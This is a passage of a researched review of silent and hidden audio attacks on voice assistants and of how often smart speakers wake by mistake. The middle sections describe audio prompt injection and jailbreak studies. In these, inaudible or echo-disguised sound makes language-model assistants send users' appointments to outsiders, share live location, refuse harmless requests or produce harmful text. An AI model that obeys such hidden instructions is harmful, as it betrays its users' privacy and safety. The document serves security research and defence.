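Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a new attack and retested an old one in *SUAD*, listed in the last row. They sent commands through tabletops to six phones, including a Galaxy S24 and a Mate X6, both released in 2024. Frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts speech, so the new attack alters the command in advance to compensate. It woke the assistants with a median success rate of at least 89.8% and got them to carry out commands, such as turning on the camera, at least 82.8% of the time.

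When the team repeated SurfingAttack on the same phones, it woke the assistant at a median rate of at most 74%. The older attack therefore still works on newer phones, though less reliably than the original demonstrations might suggest. Results were similar for the Galaxy S24 and a Galaxy S6 from 2015, which suggests that nine years of new hardware had not stopped this kind of attack on Samsung's phones. The Note 10+, released between those two models, resisted SurfingAttack in 2020, so a phone's age doesn't reliably indicate whether it is vulnerable.

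The retest's results for table materials also differed from the original's. In 2020 metal carried the commands best and plastic not at all, while in 2025 SurfingAttack went further through wood than through steel and also worked through plastic. At the higher of two power levels, the new attack succeeded 84% of the time through a 10-millimetre wooden board, but only about a third of the time through a 20-millimetre one.

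The 2025 tests are the best evidence that vulnerability to silent commands is not limited to old phones. They covered 18 devices in total, a few of which are the same model. None of the devices went on sale in 2025 or 2026, so the tests don't show whether the latest phones and speakers respond.

Conditions in most of the experiments also favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues pointed the most responsive microphone on each device at the loudspeaker. Like Yan and colleagues, they also adjusted the signal to suit each model. An attacker who knows the victim's phone model can practise on another phone of that model, but one who does not may have to guess. The laboratories were mostly quiet, and the targets mostly stayed still. The walking trials of 2025 were an exception, and their range was clearly shorter.

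### What a successful command can do

A silent command can do anything a spoken one can, so the damage depends on the assistant's own safeguards. The first is voice matching, which is meant to let only the owner wake the device. In 2017 Alexa accepted its wake word from anybody, while Siri checked the speaker. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then played "Hey Siri" in 89 others, and 35 of them woke it. They used an iPhone 4s and did not test a real owner's voice, so the 39% rate is weak evidence about current phones.

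Copying the owner's voice has since become much easier. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues doubted that anyone could synthesise a particular person's "Hey Siri" from recordings of other words, and spliced fragments of speech together instead. The model Liu and colleagues used in 2025 needs about five seconds of the owner's speech. Voice matching also applies only to the wake phrase. In 2023 Xia and colleagues knew of no assistant that checked who spoke the command that followed.

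A locked phone gives better protection, depending on its settings. Until March 2019, according to Yan and colleagues, saying "OK Google" could unlock some Android phones. Google then replaced this feature with a setting that controls whether the assistant shares personal information while the phone is locked. Yan and colleagues say this setting is commonly on, and their attack still worked when it was, but with it off an attacker would need to unlock the phone by hand to hear private messages. Owners can also turn off the assistant on the lock screen, which stops these attacks whenever the phone is locked.

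Confirmation questions hinder an attacker who can send commands but not hear the replies. In the *SurfingAttack* demonstration, Google Assistant asked whether the owner wanted to hear the text message before reading it aloud. The attacker heard the question through the hidden microphone and silently answered yes. An attacker without a microphone nearby would have to predict the question and guess when to answer.

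The assistant's spoken reply may alert the owner, so attackers usually begin by turning the volume down. In a quiet laboratory, Yan and colleagues found that replies at the lowest setting faded into the background noise about 25 centimetres from the phone. They tested this with only five volunteers, all from the laboratory, who noticed nothing as long as they did not look at their screens. An owner may still see the screen light up if the phone is lying face up, and some phones also vibrate briefly when the assistant wakes. In a noisy room, the attacker's hidden microphone may also miss the quieter reply.

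An attacker who makes a phone play a silent command to its own voice assistant often cannot hide the spoken reply by turning the volume down, because the same setting controls the command. Xia and colleagues found that Siri's replies have their own volume control, so an attacker can silence them and keep the command playing. On Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, the replies and the command share one setting, so the owner would hear the answer.

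The papers also describe more serious possibilities, such as bank transfers and unauthorised purchases, but the commands in the trials by Yan, Ning and Liu and their colleagues placed calls, sent or read out messages, took photographs, played music and changed settings. Some of these are still serious, because a silent call lets an attacker listen through the phone, and a passcode read aloud can open an account that the assistant itself cannot access.

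## Hidden sound and assistants built on language models

Older voice assistants match speech to commands their makers planned for, such as placing a call or turning on airplane mode. An assistant built on a language model accepts almost any request a person can put into words. It keeps track of the conversation and can use tools for tasks such as searching the web, sending email or operating an app. A hidden sentence can therefore do more than the silent commands of 2017 did. In a simulated test, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used altered sound to make models look up the user's appointments and email them to an outside address (*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*).

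### Instructions inside sound

In audio prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in sound so that a model follows them even though its user did not give them. This works because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any material to be worked on as one combined input, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions from the material. When asked to summarise a meeting recording, for example, the model may treat a sentence spoken in the meeting as a new request. Attackers exploit the same weakness by putting instructions in web pages, emails and images.

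A jailbreak is a related attack that gets a model to break its safety rules. The attacker is usually the user, who can choose every word. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who does not know what the user will ask and has to avoid alerting them.

Some assistants transcribe speech and pass only the text to a language model, so the model cannot use the voice to distinguish the owner from a stranger. Others process the sound directly, which preserves details such as tone and voice but also gives an attacker more to manipulate.

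### Sound that people do not hear or do not notice

An attacker can send the instruction as ultrasound or near-ultrasound and rely on the microphone to demodulate it, as in DolphinAttack and NUIT. This method needs a loudspeaker near the device.

An attacker can instead use sound that people can hear but do not notice or understand. It might be a sentence in a language the user does not speak, speech distorted until it resembles background noise, or a slight change to a song. These sounds survive in an ordinary audio file, so the attacker can put them in a podcast or video and wait for someone's assistant to process it. News coverage sometimes confuses this method with inaudible sound. In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian calls the attack by Chen and colleagues "inaudible", although it changes audible sound.

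One way to hide such a change is auditory masking, in which a loud sound can keep people from hearing a fainter one. The effect is strongest for sounds close in pitch and continues for about a tenth of a second after the loud sound stops. MP3 compression saves space by storing less detail where masking would keep listeners from hearing it. An attacker instead adds a signal in those places. A speech recogniser works from the numbers in the recording, so the added signal can affect its output even though nobody hears it.

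Researchers were using this idea against speech recognisers by 2018. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, published that year, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings slightly so that a recogniser transcribed a phrase they chose. An adversarial example is an input changed, usually by calculation, to make a model give a particular wrong answer. The calculation repeatedly uses the model's internal values to find tiny changes to the sound that make the chosen answer more likely. Schönherr and colleagues then used masking to make the changes harder to hear.

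The attacks above changed only a transcript. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues used sound to put instructions into the replies of two models that accept several kinds of input, and those instructions influenced the rest of the conversation. According to Chen and colleagues, people could hear the changes this attack made to the audio. They also write that simple filtering easily removes changes hidden by masking, so they disguised their own changes as echo.

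### Commands disguised as echo

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 openly available audio language models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. Their altered clips contain no spoken command, but the changes push the model to begin its reply with words the attacker chose. A language model writes each word based on what came before, including its own reply, so it tends to continue as if the user had asked for what the attacker's words describe.

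The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the team prepared each 15-second clip using 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 different ones. They tried six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the audio
- refusing a harmless request
- giving false information
- passing on a malicious link
- adopting a different persona
- misusing tools

Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was the most resistant, with rates of 15% to 42% on the tests without tools. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its use of only 1,000 distinct codes to represent sound, which leaves an attacker little room for fine adjustments.

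Three of the models could use tools. The attack that made a model read the calendar and then send an email worked 95% of the time on Ultravox-v5 and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often prompted the user to confirm before sending.

A short altered passage worked less often in a longer recording. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, 15 seconds of altered sound worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute clip. Doubling the passage to 30 seconds raised the rate for the ten-minute clip to 89%.

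The calculation needs access to the model's internals, so attackers cannot run it on a company's private model, but they can run it on an open model and hope the result also works on a related commercial one. The team tried this on three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral. Clips meant to cause tool misuse worked 58% of the time on Microsoft's model and 65% on the smaller Mistral model. They worked 41% of the time on a larger Mistral model, which handles sound the same way as the open version but uses a different language model. All these clips had already succeeded on an open model, so the rates for untested clips would probably be lower. Chen and colleagues say the attack still transfers poorly between different families of models.

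They call their changes imperceptible but did not test them on listeners. Instead, they calculated how much the altered sound differed from the original. Speech clips scored 3.16 on a quality scale that runs to about 4.5. They added ordinary echo to the original before comparing the two, so the score does not count the echo as a difference. A listener might notice that a clip sounds recorded in a bare room, but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

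The team also sent the sound to the models as files, so these results do not show whether the changes would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room and picked up by a microphone. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports a test in which a Chromebook laptop played specially calculated noise through the air to Qwen2-Audio. The attack worked 70% of the time, and designing the noise to work despite background sound raised the rate further. That experiment also required access to the model's internals, and it tested the model on its own, not as part of a commercial assistant.

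### Long prompts in near-ultrasound

In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models without access to their internals. They played speech at 17 to 22 kHz through an ordinary loudspeaker, and the microphone turned it back into audible frequencies.

Earlier silent commands were only a few words long, but a prompt for a language model may take up to a minute to speak, and distortion can change its meaning. The team measured how loudspeakers, rooms and microphones distort near-ultrasound and corrected for that distortion in advance.

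They used the method to deliver jailbreaks based on 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. Another language model then gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether it complied with the request and one for how specific and convincing its harmful content was.

| Model | Receives | Compliance | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.74 |
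| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The figures for the first three models are the best from four versions of the attack. For those models, an iPhone one metre from the loudspeaker recorded the sound, a cloud service transcribed it, and the team gave the model the text. The experiment shows that a long silent prompt can reach a model almost intact, but not that a phone's own assistant would wake up, accept the prompt and answer it.

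The prompts still worked at greater distances and in noise. Grok-4's compliance score fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when the loudspeaker moved from one metre to four, and to 0.70 when it stood at a right angle to the microphone. In recordings of offices, restaurants, parks and streets, the transcription service got at most 4.3% of the words wrong. Recovered speech weakens quickly with distance, but this makes little difference to a language model as long as the transcript is readable.

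Ling and colleagues also ran a listening test with 32 people aged 21 to 63. Each person heard two samples, one with background sound alone and one with the hidden prompt added, and then said which of the two a third sample matched. Average accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 52.5% across five settings, including a quiet one, and none of the averages differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing.

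The participants also rated how alike the two samples sounded. In the quiet setting the average was 4.995 out of 5, so very few can have noticed a difference, although the average could include a few people with unusually good high-frequency hearing who did. Children and teenagers, who hear these frequencies best, did not take part.

The harm in these tests was text that the model should have refused to write. Someone who wants such text would gain little by making a stranger's assistant produce it, since they could ask a model for it directly. The result matters more for other kinds of instruction. Ling and colleagues argue that the same method could deliver any spoken prompt, but they did not test it with tools.

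### Speaking at the same time as the user

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested hidden commands that play while the user is talking to an assistant that can use tools. The attacker does not have to wake the assistant, because it is already listening. The team made 2,160 attack samples covering eight settings, such as home control and banking, and tested 11 models. An attack succeeded if the model followed the hidden command instead of the user's request, and another language model helped judge whether it had.

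A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average attack success rate, 69.1%. That average covers ten types of attack, only two of which are meant to be inaudible. The table averages the results by kind of sound.

| Kind of sound | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Inaudible: ultrasound and other high frequencies | 76% | 89% |
| Audible but hard to make out, such as whispers or noise-like speech | 34% | 55% |
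| Audible speech the user may not follow, such as a foreign language or dialect | 57% | 80% |
| All ten attacks | 49% | 69% |

Results also varied widely within each group. Gemini 3 Pro followed 91% of commands that the team had broken into pulses, but only 16% of whispered ones. An attacker would choose a method that works, so the overall average is a poor guide to the risk from any particular attack.

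The high scores for inaudible attacks need careful interpretation because they come from digital tests, in which the models received audio files. Ultrasonic commands normally become speech inside a microphone, and ordinary audio files cannot store frequencies much above 20 kHz. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the ultrasound reached the models. If the files contained speech already recovered from the ultrasound, the scores measure how often a model follows a second, fairly clear voice rather than how often a silent attack succeeds in a room.

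The user would often notice that something had gone wrong. The models completed 76% of ordinary requests on average without an attack, but only 25% with a hidden command playing. Even Gemini 3 Pro fell from 93% to 41%. Someone who asks for a weather forecast and does not get one may just ask again, but has a reason to look at the screen.

The team also played attacks through the air. At half a metre, the average success rate across models and attacks was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than audible ones. A foreign-language command succeeded in 10 of 12 trials at two to five metres, but 12 trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

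In a further test, 20 volunteers from the team's own laboratory, aged 20 to 40, talked to a Doubao AI Smartphone, a Chinese phone whose assistant can operate apps. They asked about the weather and a travel route without knowing when an attack would come or what kind it would be. Inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Pulsed speech worked more often, but volunteers tended to hear it. When the attack used dialect, they often heard a voice but didn't understand what it said.

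The inaudible commands in this test came from a laboratory signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. The test is therefore good evidence that a commercial phone can respond to such commands, but weaker evidence that an attacker could send them unnoticed in a café.

### Do simulated tool calls show real harm?

Liu and colleagues ran their digital tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a tool call has no outside effect. The sandbox records which of more than 50 simulated tools the model tries to use. The team warns that these records do not prove a real product would carry out the same action.

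Some of the simulated tools are also unlike anything a careful company would offer. One corrupts all of the user's media files, and a phone maker has no reason to provide that. Another removes the limit on bank transfers, and a bank would normally require a password or fingerprint first. The sandbox still measures whether a model can tell its user's request from someone else's, and the models often failed to. The resulting harm depends on what the surrounding product lets the model do.

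Microsoft made a similar point about the work by Chen and colleagues, saying in a statement quoted by Christian that the study tested the model through direct interactions, whereas developers who build products on the model can add further protection. This is a fair description of the experiment, in which the researchers defined the tools themselves. But users then depend on each developer to add that protection.

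Asking the user to confirm an action is one such layer, and it is probably why Voxtral-Mini sent fewer unauthorised emails. It works only if the user hears the real question. *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the security company SafeBreach found a way around this in Google's Gemini voice assistant. Gemini did not read the text of hyperlinks aloud, so an attacker could send a message with a question hidden in a link. If the user heard something harmless and said yes, Gemini could treat the answer as consent to the hidden question. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google improved its filtering in November. The attack used hidden text rather than hidden sound, but it worked on a product that people were using.

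A demonstration on the Doubao phone came closer to real harm than anything else in the three 2026 studies. While a user asked about the weather and a route, a high-frequency command made the assistant turn on live location sharing in a map app and text the link to another phone. The demonstration did not run in a sandbox, and a stalker could misuse this action. But it was a single demonstration, set up by the researchers on one model of phone. They reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not claim that either has fixed the problem.

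### Newer models

The newest Google model attacked in the three studies was the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer Google's latest by December 2026. The published success rates therefore do not apply directly to current assistants. A company can also change the model or its protections without changing the phone.

The results show no clear trend that would predict how newer models behave. Among Google's models, the more capable ones followed more hidden commands: 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 51% for 2.5 Flash, 60% for 2.5 Pro and 69% for 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that better hearing makes a model more sensitive to hidden speech. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack, so its low rate is not a sign of good security.

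Alibaba's Qwen models showed the opposite trend. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, up from 82% for the older Qwen2.5-Omni, but followed 45% of hidden commands, down from 56%. It understood its users about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and was much less likely to obey hidden commands, so a model can apparently improve at understanding speech without becoming easier to hijack.

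## Why voice devices wake when nobody called them

A voice assistant can start recording when nobody has said the wake word, even without an attacker or a hidden signal. An Amazon Echo, for example, can mistake "a lesson" for "Alexa". These false wakes happen because a small program checks for the wake word all day and bases each decision on about a second of sound.

### From a score to an upload

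Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The wake-word model took up less than 2 megabytes and used about half the processor's time. The model scores how well incoming sound matches the wake word, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.57 wakes the Echo. If the score is between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo treats the sound as a near miss, keeps its light off and sends no sound to Amazon.

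After a score above the threshold, the process runs as follows:

1. The Echo turns on its light, starts streaming sound to Amazon and marks where in the stream it detected the wake word.
2. A larger speech recogniser on Amazon's servers checks for the wake word again.
3. If the servers find it, they transcribe the request and send back a spoken answer.
4. If they do not, they tell the Echo to stop streaming, and the light goes off.

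When the servers reject a wake, it ends in one or two seconds. By then the Echo has uploaded at least one to two seconds of sound, made up of the supposed wake word and about half a second before it. If the servers also mistake the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more.

The Echo sent sound from its microphone only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested that the other speakers in the study did the same, except for one made by Xiaomi. With its light off, that speaker seemed to upload sounds that had nearly woken it, apparently so that the company's servers could override its decision.

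These thresholds come from software dated October 2019, and Amazon may have changed them since. McClure (2026) reports in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* that the basic design remains.

### False wakes and missed calls

A higher threshold would prevent some false wakes, but the Echo would also fail to wake for more people who had called it. No threshold eliminates both errors, because a clearly spoken "a lesson" can match the model better than a mumbled "Alexa" from the next room.

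The Echo lowers its threshold to 0.43 while it is playing music or in a call, presumably because its own sound makes a voice harder to pick out. A phrase that scores 0.5 therefore falls just short of waking the device in a quiet room but wakes it during a song.

Manufacturers have a reason to prefer a low threshold, because owners notice at once when a speaker ignores them but may never notice a false wake that ends after a second. Even so, detectors miss many genuine wake words. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) found the word "computer", one of the Echo's optional wake words, 60 times in television captions, but only 12 of those instances woke an Echo Dot. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon tries to ignore the word when nobody is addressing the device.

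### What two laboratories measured

Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped light sensors over their activity lights. They played 13 sets of English recordings, each 24 hours long, including television shows, news broadcasts, people reading aloud and dinner party conversations.

The team played each set twice and replayed every suspected false wake ten times. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander". The table gives the results for the English wake words.

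| Wake word | False wakes in all 312 hours | In 120 hours of television |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 198 | 94 |
| Alexa | 100 | 31 |
| Computer | 80 | 31 |
| Amazon | 67 | 38 |
| Echo | 43 | 18 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 3 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 |

Most false wakes came from speech that sounded like the wake word, such as "commuter" for "Computer", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* set off a device listening for "Alexa", but six hours of assorted noise didn't wake any devices.

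The servers' second check caught about half of the errors for most wake words. Microsoft's check was much stricter and let through 8 of Cortana's false wakes. So the Cortana speaker, which woke most often, was among the least likely to keep recording, although it could still send Microsoft a short piece of sound each time the server rejected a wake.

Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix shows, containing more than a million words, to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom. They used a camera to see when the speakers lit up. The highest rate in the US tests was 0.95 false wakes an hour, from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the drama *Riverdale*. The team played 11 hours of that show, so the rate reflects only about ten false wakes. Averaged over all 12 shows, no speaker exceeded 0.40 an hour, according to the team's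 project page.

In February 2020, newspapers reported that smart speakers could accidentally record people up to 19 times a day. That figure came from preliminary findings, which the researchers replaced in July 2020 after improving their analysis.

Even on the speakers with the longest recordings, the typical false wake lasted about four seconds. But one in ten lasted at least ten seconds on Apple's HomePod and at least nine on the Google Home Mini, long enough to catch a sentence or two of private conversation.

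The two studies seem to disagree about how reliably the same sound wakes a device. Dubois and colleagues found that most false wakes recurred in fewer than a quarter of playings. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three-quarters of false wakes on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays. The results probably differ because Schönherr and colleagues counted only false wakes that the replays confirmed, while Dubois and colleagues included those that happened only once.

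Some randomness is unavoidable. Each time a recording plays, the device divides the sound at slightly different points and adds a little electronic noise, so a phrase that scores close to the threshold will pass it only some of the time.

### Predicting which phrases will wake a device

Schönherr and colleagues also looked for false wakes systematically, using a measure of how much two phrases differ in pronunciation. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of speech sounds into another:

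$$L = \frac{sS + dD + iI}{N}$$

S is the number of sounds that differ, D the number missing, I the number added and N the total number of sounds. The weights s, d and i set how much each kind of change matters. When the team fitted them to real false wakes, the best values were 1.46 for a different sound, 1.30 for a missing one and only 0.24 for an added one. Extra sounds therefore have fairly little effect on a detector, as long as the sounds of the wake word are there.

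"Alexa" has six sounds, roughly *uh-l-e-k-s-uh*. "A lesson" lacks the *k* and adds an *n*, so its distance from "Alexa" is (1.30 + 0.24)/6, or about 0.26. If every change counted equally, the distance would be 2/6, or 0.33. A more advanced version also accounts for which sounds are involved, since swapping one vowel for another matters less than swapping a vowel for a consonant.

To test the measure, the team had a speech synthesiser say 50,000 English words in ten voices and recorded which ones woke a speaker. Of the 100 words that the advanced version ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the device, compared with 17 of the 100 closest words when all changes counted equally. With the advanced version, the number rose from 9 to 24 for "Alexa" but fell from 13 to 10 for "Cortana".

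The method also works on ordinary conversation. When the synthesiser spoke phrases from transcripts of dinner parties, "my cereal" woke Apple's speaker and "fresh parmesan" woke an Echo set to "Amazon". The team has published more than 1,000 verified false wakes for other researchers to use.

Similar pronunciation explains only some false wakes. The experiment with 50,000 words produced 826 false wakes, and the team used only the 255 it could explain with its measure. Dubois and colleagues read aloud many of the captions linked to false wakes and could not wake the speakers, so the original actor's voice, the background music or the room's acoustics must also have mattered.

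### One error in a million

The most direct figure for ordinary homes comes from Garner v. Amazon, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether to wake, which is nearly once a second. About one decision in a million is a false wake, so each device has about

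$$2{,}400{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2.4$$

false wakes a month. An error rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but almost all of those decisions concern sounds other than the wake word, and each one is another chance to make the mistake. The order records that Amazon decided not to describe false wakes publicly as "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one.

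The plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total since Alexa's launch. This agrees with the calculation, but both figures come from the same court record and may be based on the same data from Amazon.

The television experiments suggest much higher numbers. At 0.95 false wakes an hour, a speaker that heard four hours of television a day would wake by mistake 114 times in a 30-day month, almost 50 times Amazon's figure. The gap is much smaller with a more typical device and wake word.

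| Basis for the estimate | False wakes in 120 hours of television |
|---|---|
| Highest rate: older Echo Dot, "Echo", *Riverdale* | 114 |
| Highest average over all 12 shows | 48 |
| "Alexa" on the older Echo Dot, worst show | 46 |
| "Alexa" on the newer Echo Dot, worst show | 22 |
| "Alexa" in the tests by Schönherr and colleagues | 31 |

Even these figures are probably too high for someone who watches each programme once. Dubois and colleagues appear to have added up the distinct false wakes from two playings and divided the total by the length of one playing. The Microsoft-powered speaker, for example, had 54 false wakes, which gives 0.40 an hour over 134 hours but 0.20 over the 268 hours the team played. Schönherr and colleagues also played everything twice. A fair estimate for "Alexa" is perhaps 10 to 30 false wakes in 120 hours of television, or roughly 4 to 12 times Amazon's monthly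 figure.

Several things could explain the rest:

- **Less television:** Amazon's average includes speakers in bedrooms and empty homes. Few of them spend 120 hours a month a metre from a loudspeaker playing dialogue.
- **Harder sounds:** television contains many voices and a lot of speech. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which tests software that judges whether speech is meant for a device, the false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on.
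- **Different counts:** the laboratories counted every time a light came on. The court order does not define the one-in-a-million rate precisely, so it may leave out false wakes that the servers rejected. Amazon may also miss those that its servers mistook for real requests.
- **Newer software:** the experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and Amazon may have improved its detectors since.

The average also doesn't show differences between homes. The court noted that a household could have false wakes every day if someone in it is called Alexa or drives a Lexus.

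In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019), 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers listened to a random selection of their own stored recordings and judged more than 10% to be accidental. The typical participant had about 1,850 recordings from 14 months of use, or about 130 a month, so this share implies at least 13 accidental recordings a month.

That is well above 2.4, even though the survey left out recordings that the assistant had already marked as unintended. But an account can cover several speakers, and some accidental recordings are not false wakes in the strict sense. One owner had a friend called Alexa, and the device woke as designed when someone said the friend's name.

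### Accents and unclear speech

Among the 12 shows that Dubois and colleagues played, the crime drama *Narcos* had the highest rate of false wakes, 6.21 per 10,000 words of dialogue across all devices combined. Many came from its Spanish dialogue. In other shows, heavy accents and quiet voices often preceded false wakes. This suggests that people whose speech a device handles poorly may face more unwanted recordings, but the shows also differed in music, sound effects and vocabulary, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of accent.

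Speakers sold in different countries also behaved differently. Most devices had fewer false wakes in the British tests than in the American ones, and few passages woke devices in both. Differences between the test rooms could explain some of this. Schönherr and colleagues examined the software of an Echo and found separate wake-word models for American and British English. They also found that a wake word can suit one language but not another. In Mandarin, "Echo" resembles *dàgē* ("big brother"), and German weather forecasts often include "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which can wake a speaker set to "Amazon".

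The same study compared 48 hours of women reading aloud with 48 hours of men and found no noteworthy difference. "Alexa", for instance, had 31 false wakes with the women's voices and 33 with the men's.

*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared detection accuracy for a Spanish wake phrase across groups of speakers. The F1 score, which accounts for both false wakes and missed calls and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.987 for speakers from central and southern Spain and 0.978 for those from the north. By age, it was highest for people aged 21 to 30 (0.996) and lowest for those aged 41 to 50 (0.983).

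These gaps are small, and the test included only 47 speakers, none aged 20 or under and just one over 50. A detector could also get the same F1 score for two groups even if it often ignores one and often records the other by mistake.

López and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps by hiding random bands of frequencies from the model during training. They report that this reduced the accent gap by 40%, but their published scores show it shrinking only from 0.0092 to 0.0089, about 3%. For age, the scores imply a reduction of 60%, not the reported 84%.

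### What owners know

In the February 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues, 48% of owners knew the companies kept their recordings indefinitely. Most of the rest thought the companies deleted them after a while. Fifty-six percent did not know they could review their recordings online. By 2020, according to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon and Google let users choose to keep recordings for only 3 or 18 months.

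A later survey of 100 users found greater awareness of the recordings but little knowledge of what to do about them. Le, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification* that 78 participants believed their assistants kept recordings. Most of those 78 thought the recordings included conversations not meant for the device, but only about a quarter thought they could review such conversations. More than three-quarters never reviewed anything, usually because they saw no need.

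The researchers then described a private conversation that an Alexa device had recorded, and 58% of participants were surprised and concerned. People can apparently know that such accidents happen and still be surprised by a specific example. The share of participants who thought users needed a way to review their recordings rose from 83% to 92%.

Le and colleagues also interviewed ten Alexa users. Seven reported how many of their records Amazon had marked as unintended or impossible to understand, and the share ranged from 6.5% to 25.2%. One person who had used Alexa for no more than two years had 3,751 such records, or at least 156 a month. Many of these records may have been real requests that Amazon failed to understand rather than false wakes. Nine of the ten users were surprised by what they found.

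Both surveys recruited people online who were mostly young or comfortable with technology. The public as a whole probably knows less.

### Ways to reduce false wakes

Manufacturers can start by choosing a better wake word. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two words instead of one, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no extra effort. In their test of 50,000 words, "Cortana" had 45 false wakes that the distance measure could explain and "Hey Cortana" had 38. Length is not the only factor, since "Echo", the shortest wake word they tested, had only 23, probably because fewer common words sound like it.

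Amazon also uses audio fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings, to stop its own advertisements from waking Echo devices. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined held 50 fingerprints and replaced about 40 of them each week, mostly with ones for current advertisements. Amazon's servers check audio against a larger collection. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, the servers can also detect the same sound arriving from many homes at once and tell the devices to stop.

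Fingerprints work only for recordings that Amazon knows about or that many devices hear together, so they can't stop a conversation in the kitchen from waking a device. They also create a privacy problem. The Echo regularly reported its matches to Amazon, and Schönherr and colleagues warn that the company could use these reports to work out what people watch.

Since April 2020, Google has let users adjust how readily its speakers respond to the wake word. Lowering the sensitivity reduces false wakes but makes the speaker more likely to miss the wake word, and the adjustment doesn't make the detector more accurate. Someone who keeps the television on all day may prefer a lower setting, while someone who relies on voice control because of a disability may prefer a higher one.

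A mute switch prevents all false wakes while it is on, but it also prevents the hands-free use people buy smart speakers for. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, only 7.8% of owners had ever switched off the microphone or unplugged the device for privacy. Schönherr and colleagues propose a spoken alternative, in which the user says "Alexa, please start ignoring me" and the speaker sends nothing to the company until someone says "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa". Ordinary speech would very rarely sound like the wake word three times in a row.

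Le and colleagues built a browser extension that alerts users to accidental recordings. It checks the user's Alexa history every second and, when Amazon marks a new record as unintended, sends a notification or changes the colour of a smart lamp. Participants said the lamp was harder to miss but could be annoying. Because the warning arrives after the recording, users can delete the recording but can't prevent it.

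The servers' second check would protect privacy better if it ran inside the speaker, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, because the device could reject a false wake without uploading anything, but the larger recogniser needs more computing power than older speakers have. *SELMA* (2025) describes a single language model that detects the wake phrase, judges whether speech is meant for the device and transcribes it. It reports that this model performs better than systems built for each task separately.

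*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) adds a correction layer that learns from how people react. Current assistants may repeat the same mistake every evening, even if the user says "stop" each time. In the proposed system, a language model first uses the transcript, the sound and the situation to judge whether the user meant to call the device. If the user then cancels the response, ignores it or has to repeat a request, the layer stores a general description of what probably went wrong, but not the sound or the exact words, and uses it in later decisions.

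The Samsung researchers tested the layer on 2,358 real requests and 1,309 false wakes from a commercial assistant. The assistant ignored an activation only if the model's confidence that the activation was a mistake reached a set threshold. The table shows results for a threshold of 0.90.

| | Model alone | With the correction layer |
|---|---|---|
| False wakes stopped | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| Clear requests accepted | 97% | 98% |
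| Requests with noise or other difficulties accepted | 89.2% | 93.5% |

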